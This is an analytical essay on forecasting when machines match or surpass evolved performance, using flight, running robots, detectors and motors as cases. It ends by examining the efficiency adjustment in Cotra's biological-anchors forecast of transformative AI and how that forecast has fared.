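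So Kokotajlo is right that more power lets engineers use worse wings and propellers. But the formula doesn't cover keeping the aircraft upright or stopping its wings from folding, and surplus power did not solve those problems for Langley. Kokotajlo ran into the first problem himself when he described a U-shaped craft with rotors on its tips and a low centre of gravity, to illustrate how simple a machine could be with engines 100 times as good. He later conceded that a low centre of gravity does not help, so the craft was still liable to tip over despite its powerful engines.

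The formula also shows that an engine can power flight without matching bird muscle's power for its weight. The pedal-powered *Gossamer Albatross* flew in 1979 on about 4 watts per kilogram of its pilot's body weight. Kokotajlo estimates that human muscle produces about a tenth as much power as bird muscle for its weight. The aircraft could fly on so little power because it was slow and very light, and had a far better glide ratio than any aircraft in 1903. The power needed for flight fell as designers learned more, so a forecaster tracking engine improvements would also have had to guess how skilled designers would become.

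Against the story of the Wrights' ingenuity, Kokotajlo argues that insight and experiment decided who flew first but not in which decade. A flight in France gives this some support. In November 1906 Alberto Santos-Dumont flew 220 metres near Paris in an awkward machine that owed little to the Wrights and had a 50-horsepower engine, four times as powerful as theirs. If the Wrights had never worked on flight, someone else would probably have flown before 1910. People who worked directly on control also solved it quickly. The Wrights began in 1899 and had a glider they could steer by the end of 1902.

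However, Maxim and Langley both had power plants in 1894 that were at least about twice as good as the one that flew in 1903. Engines were therefore good enough nine years before the first flight, longer than the "few years" Shorty allowed for working out the details. Nine years is still a small error compared with the centuries people spent trying to fly. Tracking engines in the 1890s would have produced a much better forecast than listing the mysteries of birds.

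Kokotajlo himself calls the case of flight weak evidence. He would like a more thorough study of machines with an obvious counterpart in nature, and thinks the evidence for early AI would be strong if flight turned out to be typical of them.

### Running robots had the better parts

Running gives the opposite result. In a 2024 review, Burden and colleagues compared running robots and animals part by part, and their figures include the ratio that Kokotajlo used for flight.

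| Part | Where engineers lead | Where animals lead |
|---|---|---|
| Power | batteries deliver more power per kg | fat yields more than twice as much useful energy per kg as engine fuel |
| Frame | carbon fibre is 3–5 times as stiff for its density and about 10 times as strong | bone has a fine structure that resists cracks |
| Actuation | motors have at least 10 times the peak power per kg of muscle | muscle has 2–5 times the torque per kg of a motor without gears |
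| Sensing | strain gauges are far more sensitive | a person has about 250,000 touch and stretch receptors |
| Control | signals arrive with less than a thousandth of the delay | brains have vastly more neurons and connections |

Motors had passed muscle by a factor of ten or more in power per kilogram, and gearing can close the gap in torque for robots the size of vertebrates. If power per kilogram fixed the date of parity, robots would have outrun animals well before 2024. Insect-sized robots are weaker evidence against Kokotajlo's view, because at that size the animal's parts are often better than the robot's.

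To test whether the remaining differences could explain the gap, Burden and colleagues imagine a cyborg made from the best part of each kind, with fat for fuel, carbon-fibre bones, muscles, sensors everywhere and fast electronic wiring. They suspect roboticists could not make it as agile or robust as a real animal, even in a simulation where the frame never breaks and computing is almost unlimited. If they are right, the trouble lies in putting the parts together. Changing one part limits another, or produces behaviour that neither part has alone, and there are too many combinations to try them all. Engineers also lack good ways to measure agility and robustness.

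The conclusion about putting parts together is less secure than the measurements, because the team reached it by elimination and never ran the simulation. Their comparison of control also covers mainly hardware (signal speed and number of neurons) and doesn't measure how good the instructions are. One could count the program that controls the legs as another part, and say that robots in 2024 had not matched animals on it. The choice between these descriptions makes little difference to a forecaster, because in either case the motors' performance didn't indicate the date of parity.

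### What humanoid robots could do by 2026

Since that review, two-legged robots have beaten the best human runners. The table gives winning times from the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, reported in Global Times' *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026), and from the Beijing half-marathon. Each percentage is the robot's average speed as a share of the human record speed.

| Race | Best robot, 2025 | Best robot, 2026 | Human record |
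|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 21.50 s (45%) | 8.64 s (111%) | 9.58 s |
| 400 m | 1 min 28.03 s (49%) | 38.15 s (113%) | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 m | 6 min 34.40 s (52%) | 2 min 21.64 s (145%) | 3 min 26.00 s |
| Half-marathon, autonomous winner in 2026 | 2 h 40 min 42 s (36%) | 50 min 26 s (114%) | 57 min 20 s |
| 4 × 100 m relay | – | 4 min 11.44 s (15%) | 36.84 s |

A remote-controlled robot finished the half-marathon faster, in 48 minutes 19 seconds, but the rules favored autonomous robots, according to Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026).

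The relay result differs from the others. Only one team completed the race and reached the final, because the robots had to pass a baton without colliding on a track 2.1 metres wide. The sprinters could not have entered, since they had no hands, as robotics analyst Scott Walter pointed out in Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026). Their builders had also removed joints from the arms, hips and ankles to save weight, and the robots could only accelerate in a straight line, "not stop without crashing". ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) describes one that ran 8.86 seconds in an earlier round, hit a padded barrier at the finish and fell with sparks flying from its waist. Honor had lengthened its robot's legs by 10 centimetres for the games, according to *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (Popa, 2026).

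The half-marathon result should be discounted similarly. BGR's *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record* (2026) reports that teams could pick up robots that fell, and that the winner needed help after a collision near the finish. A human runner would normally be disqualified for getting that kind of help. Even so, only 6 of 21 robots had finished the year before. Balance also seems to be improving. Global Times' *Can humanoid robots move beyond the games?* (2026) reports that a robot in a 400-metre race tripped over a fallen rival, corrected its posture and kept running.

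The best animal is still well ahead. A captive cheetah named Sarah ran 100 metres in 5.95 seconds in 2012, so the fastest robot's average speed was 69 per cent of hers. A cheetah weighs about as much as a person, so the review's finding about speed still holds for robots of human size. Kaushik Jayaram, a co-author of the review, said that engineers have no robots "significantly better than biological systems at locomotion in natural environments" (CU Boulder, 2024). That also still holds, because speed on a flat indoor track is little evidence of how well a robot would cross mud or rubble.

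News reports of the 2026 races give times but no energy use. The best evidence on efficiency is still Ranger, the walking robot that used half as much energy as a person. Its designers also got their result by building for one gait on one smooth track.

Better parts helped the sprinters. Guo Yijie, the technical director of the winning robot, credited joints with more torque and speed, and stressed the importance of reliable circuit boards and fast-discharging batteries. His account fits Kokotajlo's view better than the 2024 review does. However, the builders improved the joints, removed weight and changed the robots' proportions all at once, and nobody has published a test that separates the effects of these changes from those of better control software.

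### When a component predicts the whole

Suppose a task needs n parts, and let Tᵢ be the date when part i becomes good enough to work with the others. The date T when a machine can do the task is then at the earliest

T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

and later if engineers need time to make the parts work together. A forecaster who watches one input learns one of these dates. It is a good forecast only if that input arrives last, or if the others follow soon after it.

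The arrival of engines came close to fixing the date of powered flight because what was still missing could be tested repeatedly. In the autumn of 1902 the Wrights made between 700 and 1,000 glides, and could crash, repair the glider and go again. Langley had one full-sized machine and launched it twice. Roboticists have an even greater advantage than the Wrights because, as Burden and colleagues note, they can gather experience on many physical and simulated robots at once and copy it from one to another, whereas an improvement in cockroaches doesn't spread to cheetahs. When engineers can fail and try again this easily, a working machine should follow soon after the key input.

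Engineers can also shorten the list of parts by narrowing the task. As Walter puts it, "Specialization is easy, general purpose is not." A sprinting robot without hands or brakes needs little beyond strong joints, low weight and balance, so better joints soon make it faster. A robot that folds laundry also needs hands and the ability to see an object, judge how hard to grip it and recover when it slips.

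Solar cells are the extreme case of a narrow task. They only convert light, so when that component reaches parity, the whole device does too. In cameras, by contrast, one component can reach parity long before the whole device. Photomultipliers passed the eye in quantum efficiency in 1936, but 90 years later no camera matches the whole eye while using the same power.

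## How fast performance moves through the evolved level

The *crossing time* is how long engineered performance takes to go from half the best evolved performance to double it. Anyone who notices a machine half as good as the best animal has about that long before some machine is twice as good. For flight speed, the crossing took 10 to 13 years. On other metrics, it ranged from a single step to more than half a century, though several of the dates are approximate.

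### From growth rate to crossing time

Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, describe a technology's progress with one number, the continuous rate at which its performance grows. If that rate is g, performance at time t is

P(t) = P(0) × e^(g × t)

The crossing time follows in three steps:

1. At time t₁ performance is half the evolved value B, so P(0) × e^(g × t₁) = B ÷ 2.
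2. At time t₂ it is double, so P(0) × e^(g × t₂) = 2 × B.
3. Dividing the second equation by the first gives e^(g × (t₂ − t₁)) = 4.

Taking logarithms,

crossing time = t₂ − t₁ = ln 4 ÷ g ≈ 1.39 ÷ g

B cancels out, so the same formula applies to a swift's speed and a whale's diving depth. At a continuous growth rate of 5 per cent a year, the crossing takes about 28 years, and at 50 per cent it takes under three. Performance that rises by 50 per cent from one year to the next has a continuous rate of 41 per cent, so the crossing takes 3.4 years.

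Some records climb by a steady amount each year rather than a steady percentage. If the yearly gain is s, the crossing time is 1.5 × B ÷ s. The airspeed record rose by an average of 16 miles per hour a year up to 1956. At that rate, aeroplanes would have gone from half to double the swift's speed in 6.5 years. They took longer because the gains before 1920 were below average.

A lag also depends on how far the first machine falls short of the evolved value, as the flight records showed. If the machine achieves a fraction f of that value, steady growth gives a lag of ln(1 ÷ f) ÷ g. A technology that starts at a ten-thousandth of the animal's performance has a lag 6.6 times its crossing time, while one that starts at half the animal's performance has a lag of half its crossing time.

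Growth is rarely steady enough for a forecaster to work out the crossing time from the growth rate. Between 1903 and 1946 the distance record for aeroplanes grew at an average of 26 per cent a year, which implies a crossing time of about five years. The crossing actually took 58 years, because growth had slowed to about 6 per cent a year by the time aeroplanes approached the godwit's distance, and afterwards few people had a reason to fly further.

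Aristotle remarked on the gecko's climbing more than 2,300 years before anyone made a tape that imitated its feet. That first tape held a third as much per unit area as the gecko does. Four years later, another adhesive held four times as much as the gecko.

### Crossings in the record

| Metric | Best evolved performance | Half | Double | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level flight speed | common swift, 112 km/h | 1905 or 1909 | 1918 or 1920 | 10–13 years |
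| Non-stop flight distance | bar-tailed godwit, 13,560 km | 1928 | 1986 | 58 years |
| Depth, crewed vessels | Cuvier's beaked whale, 2,992 m | 1949–53 | winter of 1959–60 | 6–10 years |
| Photons registered | whole human eye, about 5% | 1936 | 1936 | one step |
| Photons registered | single rod, 29% | between 1936 and the 1960s | between the late 1970s and 2013 | roughly 10–77 years |
| Sunlight converted | C4 plant in rapid growth, 4.3% | 1940–54 | 1954–60 | at most 20 years |
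| Sideways grip, small patches | gecko, 9 N/cm² | 2003–07 | 2003–07 | at most 4 years |
| Mass × distance per energy in flight | albatross in still air, about 0.61 kg·m/J | 1917–40 | not reached by any machine in the AI Impacts sample | over 85 years so far |

The dates are least certain for single rods, where the start and end of the crossing are each uncertain by more than 20 years. For depth, Otis Barton came close to half the whale's depth in August 1949, when he descended about 1,370 metres in a steel ball on a cable. The *Trieste* passed the whale's full depth in 1953, so a vessel must have reached half of it between those dates.

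The two rows for photons come from the same history of detectors. The photomultiplier coating of 1936 took detectors from below half the eye's efficiency to above double it. But it left them just short of half a rod's efficiency, and engineers then needed at least another decade to get from half to double the rod's efficiency. The speed of crossing therefore depends on whether the evolved value falls within the range covered by the 1936 improvement.

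Running robots are partway through the evolved level. In 2025, the best humanoid averaged 28 per cent of the speed of a cheetah named Sarah over 100 metres. In 2026, the best averaged 69 per cent, so humanoids passed half her speed within a year. Nobody knows when, or whether, a robot will run twice as fast as a cheetah.

### How fast other technologies improve

Because there are so few complete crossings, growth rates for technologies in general are a useful check. Triulzi and Magee (2020) give measured rates for 30 technology domains in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*. The last column here applies the formula to a selection of these rates.

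| Technology | Metric | Rate per year | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn | bushels per acre | 1.2% | 116 years |
| Electric motors | power per kg | 3.1% | 45 years |
| Combustion engines | power per kg | 5.7% | 24 years |
| Batteries | energy per kg | 7.0% | 20 years |
| Solar panels | watts per dollar | 9.5% | 15 years |
| Passenger aircraft | passengers × miles per hour | 12.2% | 11 years |
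| Camera sensors | sensitivity | 15.6% | 9 years |
| Electronic computing | calculations per second | 33.0% | 4 years |
| Optical communication | data rate × distance per dollar | 65.1% | 2 years |

The median rate of improvement across the full list is about 15 per cent a year, which gives a crossing time of a little over nine years. Technologies that move things or store energy are mostly at the slow end, while those that handle information are mostly at the fast end. The time AI takes to cross the range of human ability also varies, from three years for labelling images to around fifty for chess, according to AI Impacts.

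The choice of metric affects crossing time as much as it affects parity. Solar panels improved by 9.5 per cent a year in watts per dollar, but the record efficiency of a silicon cell rose by 2.1 per cent a year, from 6 per cent in 1954 to 28.1 per cent in 2026. At that rate, crossing takes about 65 years instead of 15. Many of the rates in the full list include a price, so they probably overstate how fast engineers pass an animal on a purely physical measure. Some also rest on very little data, with only five measurements for 3D printing and fuel cells.

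*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) uses patents to estimate improvement rates for 1,757 technologies, from 1.9 to 228.8 per cent a year. At those rates, the formula gives crossing times from 73 years down to about seven months. But a similar method has sizeable errors where Triulzi and Magee can compare it with measurements. It gives half the measured rate for aircraft, three times the measured rate for computing and four times for corn.

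Costs also improve at very different rates across technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost histories for 66 technologies. The cost of transistors fell by about 50 per cent a year and that of DNA sequencing by 84 per cent (both continuous rates), while the costs of many chemicals fell by only a few per cent. Thirteen of the 66 showed no statistically significant improvement, and nuclear electricity became more expensive, so technologies like these may never pass the evolved level.

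Farmer and Lafond also provide a way to estimate the uncertainty in a crossing time. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks have permanent effects. The typical shock is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement rate. If performance behaves as cost does, a technology improving by 10 per cent a year has an expected crossing time of 14 years, with about a two-in-three chance that the actual time is between 10 and 17 years. This range assumes the forecaster knows the true average rate, and it is wider if the rate has to be estimated from a short history.

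### Whether the curve should bend at parity

All of this treats the evolved level as an arbitrary point on the engineers' curve, which is the sensible default. How fast aeroplanes improve depends on engines, materials, money and what designers know. None of these depends on the swift's top speed of 112 km/h, so there is no obvious reason for progress to speed up or slow down at that speed.

AI Impacts planned to study the shape of the performance curve around parity but never gathered the curves. The nearest published evidence is *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2016), which found that an exponential fitted performance well in all 28 technologies studied, with an r² above 0.7, where 1 is a perfect fit. These fits are weaker evidence against a bend than they seem, because a technology whose growth rate doubled halfway through its history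 would still score about 0.97. Nobody has compared these histories with an evolved level to see whether growth changes there.

The default could fail in three ways. The evolved value might lie close to a physical limit, which would flatten the curve. Matching nature might open a market and attract money, which would steepen it. Or engineers might run out of things to copy once they have caught up.

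### A limit that muscles and machines share

The best evidence for a shared limit comes from *Molecules, muscles, and machines* (Marden and Allen, 2002), which compared the greatest net force that many kinds of motors produce. Motors that work in rapid cycles averaged 57 newtons per kilogram of motor, enough to hold up nearly six times their own weight, with a standard deviation of only 14. This group includes flying birds, bats and insects, swimming fish, running animals, piston engines, electric motors and jets.

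Engineers have matched the evolved level of force per kilogram but have not surpassed it. Doubling it would take 114 newtons per kilogram, four standard deviations above the average, so the crossing time may well be infinite. Yet the same motors produce far more power per kilogram than muscle does, because power is force multiplied by speed and a machine can turn faster than an animal can flap. Marden and Allen found that power per kilogram varies enormously, so a shared limit on one metric is little evidence of a shared limit on another.

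It is still unsettled why such different motors have the same limit. In *Scaling of maximum net force output by motors used for locomotion*, Marden suggests that the cause is metal fatigue and its biological equivalent. Under rapidly changing loads, a part's working life falls steeply as the load rises. At around 50 to 100 newtons per kilogram, it falls so steeply that the choice of material hardly matters.

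The force of slow-pulling motors, such as winches and whole muscles, instead rises with mass to the power of two thirds, as it would if it depended on the motor's cross-section. In *The force has limits*, Hess, Katira and Rodriguez (2024) calculate that a plain cube of plastic could withstand about 300 times the force that a typical motor of the same mass produces. They think the gap probably exists because a motor has to pass its force through a narrow part. A car engine's crankshaft takes up less than 1 per cent of the engine's cross-section, and the filaments that carry the pull in muscle take up less than 3 per cent.

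Hess and colleagues doubt that engineers could get much more force by accepting a shorter working life. The protein myosin, which lasts about two days, lies on the same line as heart muscle, which works for a lifetime. But their examples are slow-pulling motors, so they don't really test Marden's explanation for the rapid ones. Hess and colleagues also discuss artificial molecules that could in theory pull with 30 piconewtons, where the line predicts 0.2. In an experiment, an array of these molecules started at about 10 piconewtons each and lost more than half of that within 25 cycles. The shared limit has held so far, but it looks more like a common difficulty in building motors than a law of physics.

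Other limits, such as the depth of the ocean and a detector's ceiling of 100 per cent, are further above what animals achieve. Flight efficiency is probably a milder case, because similar losses limit both aeroplanes and birds. That would help explain why aeroplanes passed half the albatross's still-air figure by 1940 but have not yet reached twice the bird's figure.

### Markets and models to copy

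Flight speed doesn't support the argument about markets. By the earliest known dates, aeroplanes took 5.6 years to go from half the swift's speed to matching it, and another 7.2 years to double it, even though the second period included most of the First World War, when governments spent heavily on aircraft. The official records show a much sharper slowdown, from 1.7 years to 8.7, partly because they have a wartime gap.

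A market usually opens when a machine beats whatever people are already using, which is seldom a wild animal. Katja Grace gives an example in a summary of AI Impacts' work on sudden jumps (Grace (2020)). Aeroplanes got faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without stopping. The first to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger liner. Aeroplanes were competing with ships, and they needed enough range to cross the ocean before their speed mattered. The argument should work better for paid work that animals or people already do, such as ploughing, where buyers do compare the machine with the evolved level.

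More money may not speed up improvement much. In the 2014 version of their paper, Magee and colleagues report that performance grew exponentially even in technologies where the number of patents did not. Patents are a crude measure of effort, but if progress followed effort closely, this mismatch should have been less common.

Most of the machines that surpassed evolution had copied very little from it, so losing a model to copy probably did little to slow their progress. Solar cells were not copied from leaves, nor photomultipliers from eyes. Gecko adhesives did copy an animal, and their best grip nearly tripled in the year after a 2007 version beat the gecko's. But one success on small patches doesn't settle whether losing a model slows progress. Robotic fish with flexible tails would be a better test, but they are still less efficient than real fish. An animal does prove that its level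 of performance is possible, and engineers lose that assurance when they try to go beyond it.

### How often technologies jump

A sudden jump in performance through the evolved level would make the crossing time very short. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, is the main attempt to count such jumps. It measures a jump as the number of years the gain would have taken at the previous rate, minus the years it actually took. Suppose a record of 600 units had been growing by two a year, and five years later someone reached 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the previous rate, so the jump is 95 years.

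Jumps of at least ten years counted as substantial and those of at least 100 years as large. A researcher then judged whether each was a clear break from an established trend, and called it robust if so. The results for 38 trends were:

| | Substantial jumps | Large jumps | Large and robust jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 12 |

Ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph and the Pyramid of Djoser, produced all 14 of the large, robust jumps. Only one of the ten, the Paris gun, has an obvious connection with an animal's performance, because it fired shells higher than any bird flies.

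These figures overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts went looking for them. AI Impacts (2019) says it gathered about ninety suggestions, partly by asking people online and partly by searching for images of abrupt graphs, and chose cases that seemed likely to contain a jump. An older page, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, calls jumps of more than ten years rare and reports only about five verified cases.

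Even rare jumps matter for crossing times, because each one spans a wide range of performance. On average, large and robust jumps occurred about once in a thousand years of a trend, but they accounted for 16 per cent of its progress on a logarithmic scale. An evolved level placed at random on that scale would therefore fall inside a jump about one time in six, or less often in trends that were not selected for having jumps.

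Some apparent jumps are the start of faster growth. The maximum brightness of artificial light grew by about half a per cent a year until the 1940s and then by an average of 90 per cent a year for 65 years, according to Grace. Crossing an evolved level would take about 280 years at the slower rate and about two years at the faster one.

Incomplete records also make jumps look bigger than they were. When AI Impacts knew only that progress had happened between two dates, it assigned all the progress to the later date. Missing records have a similar effect. Grace says the Paris gun reached an altitude of 25 miles when the previous record was about one mile, set by another German gun, but her group's own table lists a balloon at 7,280 metres (4.5 miles) in 1803. Weather balloons had probably gone higher by the 1890s.

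The 1803 balloon counts as a jump of 1,693 years, the largest in the altitude data. It rose only 1.8 times as high as the balloon of 1784, and the jump is so large because the calculation assumed a previous rate of under two metres a year. Spread over the 19 years between the two flights, the gain is about 3 per cent a year. At that rate, a crossing would take 44 years.

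## Using the efficiency gap to estimate the computing power AI needs

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), an influential AI forecast, drew on Paul Christiano's survey of machines and organs. It starts from the amount of computation a human brain does and assumes that an AI system of similar ability would need about ten times as much, partly because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than evolved ones. That factor of ten adds about four years to the forecast at the growth rate Cotra expected. Her guess about how fast AI algorithms would improve turned out to matter more.

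### From a brain to a training budget

Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Running a trained system takes a certain number of FLOP per second, and training it takes a far larger total.

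Her figure for the brain came from her colleague Joe Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts for a 2020 report published by Open Philanthropy. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal roughly once a second or less. If handling one signal takes between 1 and 100 FLOP, the brain does the equivalent of about 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Cotra used 10^15 as her central value, and her main calculation runs as follows:

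1. Multiplying the brain's 10^15 FLOP per second by ten gives 10^16 for the AI system.
2. A neural network of the 2020 type that did this much computation would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
3. The amount of training data grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power of 0.8, which gives about 10^13 data points.
4. Each data point takes H seconds of experience. H is the effective horizon, or how long the system must run before its trainers can tell whether a change made it better or worse.

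Training then takes

training FLOP = FLOP per second × H × number of data points

The middle values multiply to 10^29 × H. Cotra's full calculation used probability distributions and gave a result nearer 10^30 × H. For a horizon of about eight hours (H ≈ 30,000 seconds), that result is 3 × 10^34 FLOP. A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, so the training run would have cost thousands of times the world's annual output. Cotra then estimated when cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets would make the run affordable, and her median date was 2052.

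She also tried other starting points, which she called anchors. Most of the medians here come from a 2022 explainer by the research group Epoch AI.

| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in one human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^27 to 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 65% for all three horizons |
| Brain-sized neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | |
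| Brain-sized neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. The evolutionary figure assumes that 10^21 animals were alive at any time over a period of 10^16 seconds, and that each had a brain like a nematode worm's, which Cotra estimated to run at 10^4 FLOP per second.

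### One order of magnitude or two and a half

Accounts differ on the size of Cotra's adjustment. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, put it at one order of magnitude in *Biological Anchors* (2022). In 2026 one of his readers, David Schneider-Joseph, quoted Cotra as estimating that machines were about 2.5 orders of magnitude behind the brain, plus or minus one.

Cotra's report supports Alexander's figure. Its central estimate for the AI system is 10^16 FLOP per second, which it describes as one order of magnitude above her central estimate for the brain. The figure of 2.5 orders probably went into that result, since it is the midpoint of the two to three orders that Christiano gave as typical. Cotra also had evidence for a smaller gap. An AI system only has to do work that people now want done, whereas evolution shaped the brain for many other tasks, and she took off about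 an order of magnitude for that. She also compared AI systems with animals whose brains do a similar amount of computation. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, used about as much as a honeybee and seemed to her about as sophisticated. Alexander wondered what ability the two could be compared on.

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra used a median adjustment of three orders of magnitude, which she called somewhat arbitrary. She compared the brain's computation per second to the energy an organ uses to operate, and the computation of a whole childhood to the energy needed to build the organ. She read Christiano's survey as putting machines one to three orders of magnitude behind evolution's designs in operation and three to five behind in manufacture.

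One order of magnitude fits the corrected survey better than 2.5 orders of magnitude, but the survey has only six entries on energy in operation, so the match may be due to chance.

### How far the adjustment moves the date

A larger model does more computation per second and also needs more training data, so the adjustment affects the total training computation through both. Multiplying the computation per second by 10 multiplies the data by 10^0.8, or about 6.3, and the total training computation by about 63. Cotra rounds this to two orders of magnitude more training computation for each order of magnitude more computation per second.

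The delay then depends on how fast *effective compute* grows. Effective compute is the computation in the largest training runs multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If it grows by a factor of r each year, then

delay in years = extra orders of magnitude of training ÷ log₁₀ r

Cotra expected growth of about 3.6 times a year, according to Alexander's 2026 review of the forecast. The actual rate was about 10.7.

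| Change in the estimate | Extra training, orders of magnitude | Delay at 3.6× a year | Delay at 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment of one order instead of none | 2 | 3.6 years | 1.9 years |
| Adjustment of 2.5 orders instead of one | 3 | 5.4 years | 2.9 years |
| Long horizon instead of short | 5 | 9.0 years | 4.9 years |
| Brain at 10^17 FLOP per second instead of 10^13 | 8 | 14.4 years | 7.8 years |

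These delays assume steady growth, but Cotra expected growth to slow. After 2025, she expected chip prices to halve every 2.5 years, the computation needed for a given result to halve every two to three years, and budgets to double every two years. Together, these trends multiply effective computing power by about 2.5 each year. At that rate, the one-order adjustment delays her forecast by five years. Even so, disagreements about examples such as dialysis machines can't move the forecast by decades. Uncertainty about the brain itself affects it about four times as much as the whole adjustment does.

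### Kidneys, solar panels and learning algorithms

Schneider-Joseph objected that most of the survey had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020. Comparing dialysis machines with kidneys would have given much the same figure twenty years earlier or later, although algorithms changed enormously in that time. Alexander reprinted the objection in *Open Thread 422* and asked whether everyone had missed this.

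The histories of other machines support his view. Aeroplanes became 1 to 3 per cent more energy-efficient a year for most of the twentieth century, which amounts to a factor of less than two over twenty years. Cotra assumed that the computation needed to train a given AI system halves every two to three years, which amounts to a factor of about 250 over the same period. That is 2.4 orders of magnitude in training, or 1.2 in operation. By her assumptions, the right adjustment in 2000 would have been more than double the one she used for 2020, in orders of magnitude.

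The gap in Christiano's comparison of processors with brains did narrow quickly. He estimated that a cheap processor in 2000 delivered 25 million FLOP per second per watt, and the V100, a graphics chip released in 2017, delivers nearly 7,000 times as much. But this measures the energy each operation uses. Cotra needed to know how many operations a task takes, which a more efficient chip doesn't reduce.

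Some of Cotra's other evidence does concern learning algorithms. The language model GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. AlphaStar needed 10,000 lifetimes of experience, and OpenAI Five, which plays Dota, needed 200. These systems therefore used two to four orders of magnitude more experience than a person gets in a lifetime, though none could do everything a person can.

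Later training runs also support some adjustment to the lifetime anchor. Unadjusted, the anchor implies that about 10^24 FLOP is enough to train AI that transforms the economy. Epoch AI estimates that Google's language model PaLM, announced in 2022, was trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and PaLM did not transform the economy. The size of the adjustment should come from comparisons between learning systems. Comparisons involving organs and solar panels are at best a fallback for a forecaster who has no comparisons between learning systems.

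### Whether evolution's costs predict engineers' costs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of AI, made a broader objection in 2021. He argued that blind selection and engineers who can plan use resources so differently that the amount one needs does not predict the amount the other needs. Alexander illustrates the worry with an imaginary Victorian who notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that people will do so once they can build ships as big as the Moon.

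Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique was aimed at assumptions Cotra had not made. In the discussion that followed, he added that the comparison with evolution was a minor part of her report and served mainly as an upper bound. It can be fair to guess that one process will need no more computation than another did, even if the two are very different.

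That is a good defence of the evolution anchor. If blind selection found the human brain with 10^41 FLOP, engineers who can plan should not need more, provided the estimate counts everything that mattered. But the factor of ten is a guess about the typical ratio between engineers' designs and evolved ones, not an upper bound, and Yudkowsky doubts anyone can know that ratio. Cotra allowed for the scatter in Christiano's survey by widening her distribution by about two orders of magnitude, which is roughly what the survey supports.

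Yudkowsky also argued that the brain is far from the best possible computer, because each of its operations uses about half a million times the minimum energy that physics requires. Others in the debate disputed that number. Even if it is right, we can't infer from it how many operations intelligence takes, and the comparison of processors has the same weakness.

Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that selection did not specifically minimise the brain's total computation. It favoured small brains and short childhoods, for separate reasons. A commenter replied that the factor of ten may already account for this, since birds did not evolve for power-to-weight ratio alone either, and forecasters still compare them with aeroplanes on that measure. To justify a further correction, one would have to identify a selection pressure that increased the brain's computation by more than competing pressures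 typically reduce the efficiency of other organs.

The commenter is right that nobody should make the same correction twice. But a ratio averaged over many organs includes only the average efficiency lost to evolution's other goals, and the loss for the brain could be much higher or lower. The reply also doesn't address Kokotajlo's narrower point that the formulas linking a network's size to its training data describe systems built to save computation, and may not fit the brain. For all anyone knows, the brain would work better with a thousandth of its synapses and ten times the training.

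### How the forecast fared

Nobody has yet built AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, so Cotra's date of 2052 is still untested, but her assumptions about growth can already be checked. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander reviews them using John Crox's 2025 report card, with data and projections from Epoch AI. The table gives yearly growth factors. The expected figure for computation is the expected total divided by the expected improvement in algorithms.

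| | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | about 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

Algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. Over five years, the expected rate multiplies effective compute by about 600 and the actual rate by about 140,000. The error in the growth rate therefore amounts to 2.4 orders of magnitude, more than the two that the efficiency adjustment had added to the training estimate.

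Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and when she shared the *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described the numbers as "very much in flux". Her main source was Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's study of programs that recognise images. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet fell by a factor of 44, or about 1.7 a year. Cotra suspected that progress on a broader task would be slower, so she reduced the rate to about 1.3. That reduction explains a third of her error on algorithms. The rest came from algorithms at the frontier improving faster than those in the study. Alexander says later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simple gains, and hard ones.

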